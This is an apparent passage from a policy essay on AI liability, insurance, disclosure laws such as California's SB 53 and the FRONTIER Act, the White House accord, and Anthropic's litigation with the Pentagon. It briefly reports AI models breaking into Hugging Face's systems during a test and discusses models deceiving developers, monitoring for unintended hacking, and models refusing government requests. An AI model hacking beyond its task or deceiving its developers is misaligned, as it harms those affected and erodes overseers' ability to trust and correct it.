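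Insurers respond to that kind of uncertainty by excluding the risk from coverage. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck fought its insurers in court for years because they classed the attack as an act of war. Lloyd's of London has since required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for AI in several kinds of business policy, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

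In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year, another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining a safety standard, audits against it and insurance for AI agents. This private certification is developing without a statute, which should appeal to anarchists as well as classical liberals. But these products mainly cover ordinary commercial mishaps, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong answers, so they don't show that anyone would insure a developer against a catastrophe.

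A duty to insure becomes a ban if nobody sells the required cover. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Insurers often refuse cover because they don't know how dangerous a project is, though a libertarian might accept the refusal as the market's judgment that the project is too dangerous. No insurer could pay for the worst case either. American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay in claims, a fifth of the $5 trillion loss in Ball's example.

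### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress therefore promised up to $500 million more in public money and capped the operator's liability at the combined $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool. Operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The total is about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ten times the American pool.

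A liability cap means the industry isn't paying for its worst risks, and libertarian critics have long called it a subsidy. It also weakens the safety incentive insurance was meant to provide, since an operator pays no more for a $100 billion accident than for a $16 billion one. Anyone who proposes a similar cap for AI will have to explain why taxpayers or victims should bear the remaining losses.

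The pool is a better idea than the cap because each owner pays for the others' accidents and so has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant. This is a working example of Ball's shared penalty, although a federal regulator backs it and power companies in different regions don't compete much. AI developers compete fiercely and would be much less willing to show one another their methods. Five developers pledging $10 billion each would also create a pool of only $50 billion, which is 1% of Ball's $5 trillion.

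### What California kept

California came close to trying Ball's scheme with SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The March 2025 version would have required the attorney general to license private certifiers, and would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. This defense was broader than Ball's because it excluded only claims of intentional misconduct.

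The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity relieves a company of the need to be careful and leaves injured people with losses that aren't their fault. The safeguards were also weak, since certifiers would have audited their own independence and the attorney general couldn't change their plans. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of bodies were qualified to be certifiers and that it was one of them. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, according to its title page.) The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's plaintiffs' lawyers, who are unusual allies, both opposed the bill.

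By May 2025, the bill had replaced the full defence with a weaker rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Later drafts dropped the presumption too and proposed a state commission to set AI safety standards. The Chamber replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else. Its objection, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), closely resembles Hayek's argument about the limits of central planners' knowledge. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the commission.

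| | Draft of March 2025 | Version of May 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | Attorney general | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers use them? | No | No | No |
| Effect on an injury lawsuit | Certificate defeats the claim | Court presumes reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise | Audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

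The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), keeps government-approved private assessors, now called independent verification organisations. The companies they assess may pay them, but not on terms that depend on the result, and the agency must decide when to suspend or remove an assessor for conflicts of interest or shoddy work. The law drops the safe harbour, which was most of a developer's reason to take part. That also removes Ball's penalty for choosing a lax certifier, which was the loss of that protection. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a legal briefing, suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour but says the phrase about relevance is unclear. A plaintiff could presumably also use an audit that found a problem the company then ignored.

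The mandatory rules in California's package apply to auditors. From January 2029, under a companion law, AB 1405, nobody may carry out an audit of AI controls required by state law without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a client if a financial interest could impair their judgment. This resembles the licensing of hairdressers, which some libertarians oppose, though registering is easier than passing an exam. OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them for adding a separate Californian regime while national standards were still developing.

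Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered the agency to finish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, eight months before the statute's deadline. He also asked experts whether such organisations should work inside frontier companies and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for their models. People who fear that a mild rule will grow can point to how soon he took these steps.

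Bills in other legislatures keep private auditors but make their use mandatory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an Illinois bill that requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. It also describes a draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would have a federal centre license verification organisations, similar to Ball's certifiers, and require developers to use one twice a year.

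### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

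Every part of the accord is voluntary. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump telling reporters, "They understand that they have to self-police." A company pays no fine for breaking its promise and gets no protection from lawsuits for keeping it. It picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common test and gives nobody the power to disqualify a bad auditor. A lax auditor therefore risks even less than it would under Ball's scheme.

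Libertarians have little reason to object to a promise that a company is free to break, except that an invitation to the White House to sign it creates pressure. The accord might still gain some legal force, because its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and courts consider industry custom in negligence cases. If those standards become normal in the industry, a hospital's lawyer could ask a developer why it ignored them.

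## Disclosure requirements as the least intrusive rule

A hospital's lawyer can't ask why an AI developer ignored its own safety plan unless she knows what the plan said. Without a disclosure law, the developer decides whether to reveal it. Disclosure rules remove that choice, but the developer still decides what to build and when to release it. Advocates therefore often present disclosure as the one AI rule that every free-market listener could accept.

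### Why markets need what developers know

Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, start from the fact that developers hold much of the information others need to manage AI's risks. From a free-market perspective, insurers, customers and courts need this information most.

The two models in the earlier insurance example had fair premiums of $1 million and $10 million a year. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each developer about the average, $5.5 million. The careful developer then overpays by $4.5 million and gains nothing from its care. If that developer drops its policy, the insurer is left with only the dangerous model and must raise the price to $10 million. Published test results would let the insurer charge each developer the right amount, without any official setting the price.

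A victim who can read a developer's safety policy may be able to show that the developer broke it, which is easier than proving to a jury what a careful company would have done. A company that publishes a false account of its precautions deceives the people who rely on it. Even a minimal state punishes fraud, so a rights-based libertarian can support the part of a disclosure law that punishes false statements.

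The law has to require disclosure because voluntary disclosure doesn't help strangers. It can work for customers, since a careful developer would publish its results to get the lower premium, and customers could draw their own conclusions about developers that kept quiet and take their money elsewhere. But Hugging Face did not learn whose models had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward, and a less candid developer might have said nothing.

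### Four duties under one name

People use "transparency" for four duties that restrict a company in different ways. Publishing a safety policy means disclosing how the company tests its models and what it will do if a test goes badly. The company can write a weak policy, but everyone can read it. Incident reporting means telling officials, usually in confidence, when something has gone wrong, and the law defines what counts as an incident.

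Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who report a danger, and it doesn't require the company to write anything. Libertarians may object that this interferes with freedom of contract, since an employee might have accepted a high salary in return for silence. But the people in danger never agreed to that silence, and the common law has long limited such bargains. An English court held in 1856 that nobody can bind an employee to keep wrongdoing secret.

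An outside audit is the most intrusive disclosure requirement, because it lets somebody else examine the company and judge its precautions. A listener who accepts that a company must publish its policies hasn't agreed to let an auditor inspect its systems. An advocate who calls both "transparency" will seem to be hiding the difference.

### The proposal by Ball and Kokotajlo

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, had opposed the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more alarmed about AI, disagreed with him. About two weeks after the veto, the two published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

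Under their proposal, a company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in one of its models, without explaining how it produced that capability. The government's AI Safety Institute could announce the news without naming the company. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as well as safety cases, which explain why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with the sensitive parts removed. No regulator would have to approve these documents. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would get roughly the protection SB 1047 had offered.

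Neither man had to change his forecast to agree to this. Both were very unsure how fast AI would advance, and they thought an uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. They also feared that companies could build a system able to change the world without anyone but the companies and a few senior officials knowing about it. Libertarians should find that fear especially persuasive because it is about secret power.

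The proposal included neither incident reports nor outside audits. Ball and Kokotajlo also said that companies could adopt each measure voluntarily, so they agreed more firmly on what the public should know than on whether the state should require companies to publish it.

Their proposal was an early version of the compromise, but not the direct source of the laws that followed. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces California's approach to the later California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that included Ball, Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ball has since worked in the White House and is now at OpenAI. A suspicious listener might discount his current views for that reason, but he made this proposal before taking either job.

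### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

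New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on the state's general labour law.

Illinois followed both states with SB 315, which added a yearly outside audit. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls this the first mandatory annual audit of large-scale AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

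The federal proposal began in June 2026 as a 269-page draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. They put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. Large developers would also have to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

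| Law | Who needs an outside audit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large-scale models, every year | Enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | "Very large" developers, by federally licensed bodies | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

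*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants stricter state laws to remain in force alongside the bill.

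California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception reveals a greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that it owed California no report, even though an insurer trying to price AI risk would have wanted one.

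### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement isn't too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

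Two 2024 rulings by a federal appeals court show how this could threaten an AI law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not require social-media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and report their findings to the state. California had defended both laws partly as transparency measures.

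Elon Musk's company xAI made the same argument in a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling helps supporters of disclosure, but it was preliminary and concerned training data, not safety. xAI and the Justice Department also challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled.

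A duty to publish a safety policy seems fairly safe under these cases, because the company writes the policy and the law mainly requires it to disclose the contents. A duty to estimate catastrophic risk is easier to challenge, since experts disagree about that risk and a developer may sincerely think it is close to zero. Legislators can make a challenge harder by asking which tests a company ran and what the results were. Whistleblower protection is safer still, because it lets employees speak without requiring the company to say anything.

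### Costs for small firms

Thierer's testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* quotes scholars who say that "paperwork favors the powerful," because large companies can afford to get through it and small ones can't. He worries that many different state laws would suffocate small developers.

Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, cites an estimate that California's privacy act imposed $55 billion of compliance costs on between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses. That is about $96,000 to $3.5 million per business. He also cites a study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected in Europe after its privacy regulation took effect.

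These figures are a serious reason to be wary of broad disclosure laws, but SB 53's main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Even $3.5 million would be only 0.7% of that threshold. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office makes a similar case for his bill, saying that tying its duties to large research budgets leaves smaller innovators free to build new technologies.

Thierer's objection is stronger against several sets of rules than against one. A safety policy written for California might satisfy New York at little extra cost, but if the states defined incidents differently and set different deadlines, lawyers in each state would have to check every incident. Small firms could also face these costs if legislators later lowered the thresholds.

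### Secrets and attackers

A detailed safety report could help people who want to misuse or steal a model. If a developer explains which tricks get past its safeguards, criminals will try them. If it announces that an unreleased model can find flaws in power-station software, foreign spies learn which model to steal.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let companies remove trade secrets and security details before they publish. The anonymous announcement that Ball and Kokotajlo propose would also keep spies from learning which company to target. But a company can use redactions to hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. California therefore requires it to justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

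Sending reports to officials privately carries a different risk, that someone will leak them. The FRONTIER Act would let every state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports, so as many as 50 more offices could have them. A libertarian who doubts that government can keep secrets has a good reason to prefer a single recipient and short reports.

### Whether reporting turns into licensing

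Free-market critics worry that a disclosure law could expand in stages. A company files a safety plan, an agency gains the power to call the plan inadequate, and eventually the company can't release anything without the agency's approval. Marar describes a privacy bill, considered by Congress under President Biden, that came close to the middle stage. It would have required companies with large amounts of data to send impact assessments to the Federal Trade Commission, which could have rejected them for lacking detail.

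Supporters of disclosure openly expect more rules. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues, among other things, that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is necessary. By October 2026, the company had gone further, suggesting that California let officials ask a court to block the release of a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models*. Kokotajlo has also gone further. He now presents a programme that includes the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which discusses who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres.

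Events in Illinois support part of the fear. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had dropped an audit requirement from an earlier draft. Within ten months, Illinois had made audits compulsory in a law with the same basic design. Beier and MacCarthy then proposed using mandatory audits as the basis for a government licence that every frontier model would need, although an audit would count as approved if officials didn't act within a set time.

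But Illinois has not created a licence. Its audits are yearly and not tied to releases, so a developer can release a model the week before its auditor arrives. The plan in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* is closer to a licence, because auditors would have to verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a model. Disclosure duties can grow quickly, as they did in Illinois, but so far they have led to inspection there and not to a requirement for permission.

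The FRONTIER Act gives more grounds for the concern. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The Secretary might well learn about the risk from a report the same bill required. The bill already contains both the reporting requirement and the suspension power, so a libertarian can object to the combination without predicting future abuse.

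Legislatures can also shrink rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based on notices, which the privacy group EPIC says removed important safety and testing requirements. Blocking disclosure laws also wouldn't stop the government from restricting developers by other means. The Trump administration used export controls to order Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, though it later rescinded the order. A bill's supporters could answer the fear of licensing more directly if the bill denied the agency any power to reject a safety plan and required a judge's approval before anyone suspends a model.

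### What free-market organisations accept

Cato Institute analysts are most comfortable with voluntary disclosure. Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the audits in the White House accord, partly because developers can choose auditors the government hasn't licensed. It notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises, which would give the accord more force than a purely voluntary one. It also raises the questions of who would judge whether a company's controls are "robust" and what would happen to a new developer that never signed.

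Cato accepts that Congress is the right body to legislate on AI. In its first response to the Obernolte-Trahan draft, it asked for narrow answers to specific problems and promised a detailed analysis later (Cato Institute, 2026). In October, Londono favored voluntary NIST standards over federal mandates and, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected expression.

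After the November election, Londono recommended that a law set a clear threshold for the risks it covers and require a judge's decision before any shutdown. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first recommendation, since its definition of catastrophic risk uses nearly the same figures for deaths and damage as the Anthropic draft that Londono quoted. Its emergency orders are a much bigger obstacle. A bill limited to published policies and incident reports would avoid the shutdown problem, though it would still be a mandate.

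Other organisations are further from accepting a disclosure requirement. R Street's Thierer has asked Congress for a moratorium on new AI mandates, to give innovators a "learning period". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* recommends regulating only where someone has shown that existing law falls short, and calls fears of an AI apocalypse highly speculative. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, published by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, McGarry (2026) calls the AI rules of California, Colorado and New York heavy-handed and ill-considered.

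These groups do not all accept mandatory disclosure. Ball supports it, Cato might accept a version with strict limits on government power, Thierer wants to stop new mandates altogether, and anarchists reject any statute. They have much less reason to disagree about punishing a company that lies about precautions it chose to publish, because the punishment is a remedy for deception. An advocate could start there and argue separately for making publication compulsory.

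Wiblin sees some signs of veto-proof majorities for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. Neither requirement gives officials control over a release, so free-market groups' response to a bill containing only those two would show whether they object to disclosure itself or to the powers legislators have attached to it.

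## AI surveillance and state coercion as reasons for limits

Free-market critics of the FRONTIER Act's suspension powers mostly fear the state. Some advocates of AI rules appeal to that fear by arguing that anyone who worries about tyranny should want limits on AI.

A government that wants to watch and control a population has always needed many people to do the work. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants, in a country of 16 million. All of them took up money or effort, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the attempted coup soon collapsed. The argument goes like this:

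1. The cost of watching and coercing people, and the consciences of those who do it, have limited what states can do.
2. AI can do much of this work cheaply and without objecting.
3. A state freed from those limits would probably coerce people more.
4. So people who fear the state should want limits on AI.

If one official could follow the messages, movements and purchases of 50 people, watching all 340 million Americans would take 6.8 million officials. At $100,000 each, they would cost $680 billion a year, which Congress could hardly overlook. If AI could do the same work for $20 a person, the cost would fall to $6.8 billion, which would fit into an American intelligence budget of around $100 billion.

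In *Pentagon to Anthropic*, an article for Reason, Brown reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that a fully autonomous weapon might not refuse an order that violates the Constitution, whereas a soldier can. Amodei also worried that AI could help a government track protesters and political opponents.

AI doesn't remove either limit completely, since somebody still has to build the system and, for now, make the arrests. But the state might need only a few hundred engineers to cooperate, instead of a few hundred thousand officials and informants. If so, it matters a great deal whether those engineers can refuse. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that the system is "functioning as intended" when a government has to look authoritarian to force unwilling scientists to build mass surveillance.

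### Limits on the government or limits on developers

"Limits on AI" can mean limits on what the government may do with AI or on what companies may build. Speakers often argue for limits on government and then ask the audience to support limits on companies.

The premises directly support limits on government use of AI. A law could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to compile a profile of someone, or require a human to approve every use of lethal force. Such a law would restrict officials rather than developers, so even a believer in the minimal state could support it. An anarchist would agree with its aim but doubt that a state would obey it.

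Existing law leaves a gap that a limit on the government's use of AI surveillance could fill. Federal agencies have bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant, on the theory that the Fourth Amendment doesn't cover records anyone can buy. AI could combine all of those records, which is more than a person could search.

The same premises support limits on development only if several more are added. One is that limits on government use would fail, perhaps because agencies would break them in secret. That's plausible, but a government that ignores limits on itself may not enforce limits on companies fairly. Another is that limits on development would also keep the technology from the government. If a law stopped companies from building powerful models but exempted the armed forces, only the state would have the technology, which is the worst outcome for someone who fears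 the state.

The advocate also has to show that private AI endangers people's freedom more than it protects it. Encryption is an awkward precedent for that argument. In the 1990s, American officials restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let them listen to encrypted phone calls. People who feared surveillance campaigned for fewer restrictions on developers, and largely won. Private AI might likewise help people find the software flaws that spies use, or search thousands of pages of government records for abuses. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption mostly helps people keep secrets, while AI also helps whoever holds the most data, which is often the state.

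Someone who fears the state can therefore consistently support a strict law against AI surveillance while opposing all safety rules for developers. To persuade that person to support safety rules, an advocate still needs the arguments about risks to strangers.

### Anthropic's two refusals

In 2026, the Pentagon tried to punish an AI company for refusing to sell its product for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

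American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, the company's policy allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

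At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Dean Ball, whom Brown quotes, called this pair of threats incoherent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable.

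On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth chose the designation, announcing the same day that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its email. In early March, the Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes.

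Many voters would find the Pentagon's argument reasonable. Hegseth said that Anthropic was seeking a veto over military operations, which belong to an elected president and his appointees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the populist America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that commanders can't be sure what a product will do if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

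That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a boot manufacturer should have to stop using Claude.

### What free-market groups defended

The Cato Institute joined two civil-liberties groups, FIRE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in a brief supporting Anthropic. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), one of the brief's two main claims was that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The other was that Anthropic's choices about what Claude will produce are a form of expression, so forcing the company to change them would be "classic compelled speech".

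Other free-market organisations also sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a separate brief from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation. In the American Enterprise Institute commentary *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) criticises officials who make flimsy national security claims against businesses.

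These groups could take this position without supporting a safety statute. They were defending a company's right to decide what it sells and on what terms, which would equally protect a company that wanted to sell the Pentagon an unrestricted model. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance opposes several states' AI rules, which is consistent with its foundation's support for Anthropic because both positions protect a company from the government. Brown said it would have been disappointing but not outrageous if the Pentagon had merely cancelled the contract.

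The brief's free-speech theory could make some safety rules harder to defend. If Claude's answers are Anthropic's expression, a statute that requires developers to make their models refuse certain questions also regulates expression. A court might still uphold a narrow rule against giving out instructions for making a pathogen, but the developer would have a constitutional argument against it. An advocate who praises the brief can expect companies to use its reasoning against safety mandates.

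A right to refuse also gives the public little protection when several companies can do the same work. Suppose five companies could each build a surveillance system, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only 33% (0.8⁵), so the government will probably find a willing supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. People who fear surveillance therefore need a law that binds the government whichever company supplies the model.

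### Two courts and two supply-chain laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under each statute go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's entire rationale rested on a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. According to the memorandum, Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government had since backed away from the claim that the company had a back door into models it had already delivered. The government's remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust a company that criticised them in the press.

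Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before punishing it. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded a 2010 law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. That law did not let him cut a company off from military contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon's alarm was hard to believe, because the day after the designation its chief negotiator emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". In *Supply chain risk stories*, on the blog Techdirt, Gellis and Masnick report that Lin set the designation aside and issued a permanent injunction. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

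The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the case over it went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, a three-judge panel declined to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war.

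On 25 September, the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its restrictions by training them into the model. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He also found that Anthropic was excluded for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions about AI policy.

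The wording of the 2018 law helped the government because it covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the majority also took into account earlier occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

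Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, said Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She thought the decision left contractors a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her dissent should interest anyone who accepts the argument about conscience. A model that refuses to spy on citizens is about as close as software comes to a soldier who refuses an unlawful order, and the majority treated a company's ability to build in such refusals as a reason to exclude it. But the majority's worry is real. If a missile-defence system stopped working because a company disapproved of the war, people could be killed, and nobody elected the people who trained the system. The Pentagon can avoid that risk by not buying Claude. A libertarian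 can accept that decision and still object when the government also labels the company a security threat and bars it from other firms' defence contracts.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from defence contract work, while Lin's ruling still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

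### The June export controls

In June 2026, the administration used another power against Anthropic: export controls, which restrict the sale of militarily useful goods and technology to foreigners. It ordered the company to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both went offline. The administration later rescinded the order.

This time the government was interfering with sales to other people, so nobody could defend the order by saying that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A classical liberal who thinks the state should provide national defence might still accept an export restriction on a model that could help a hostile government attack power stations. That person would want to know what evidence officials had, how long the restriction would last, and whether a judge could review it.

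The June order supports Londono's complaint that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. In about four months, the administration had threatened Anthropic with a 1950 law, designated it under 2010 and 2018 laws, and then used export controls. None of these was an AI safety law. Blocking new statutes would leave these powers in place, which is a problem for libertarians who hope that doing so will keep the state away from AI.

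### Dean Ball's case for defining the state's role early

Ball thinks sceptics of government should help write the law on catastrophic risk before security agencies take control of AI. In Hyperdimensional, he predicts that once the agencies understand what frontier models can do, they will try to keep them for themselves and whomever they consider worthy. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia", because it would give the state an unprecedented tool of tyranny and deny everyone else the benefits of AI. He sees the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as an early example.

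In his view, most libertarians who share this fear have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist, and their arguments have become more elaborate as the evidence has grown. He thinks this gains them a little time at best. If they deny the problem until a disaster happens, other people will decide the response. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hardly anyone was in a position to argue for a narrower law.

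Ball therefore wants sceptics to "own the issue" and set narrow boundaries for the state while they can. His private certifiers would stand between the agencies and the companies. He borrows the phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen wants methods that are somewhat useful for safety and give governments some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

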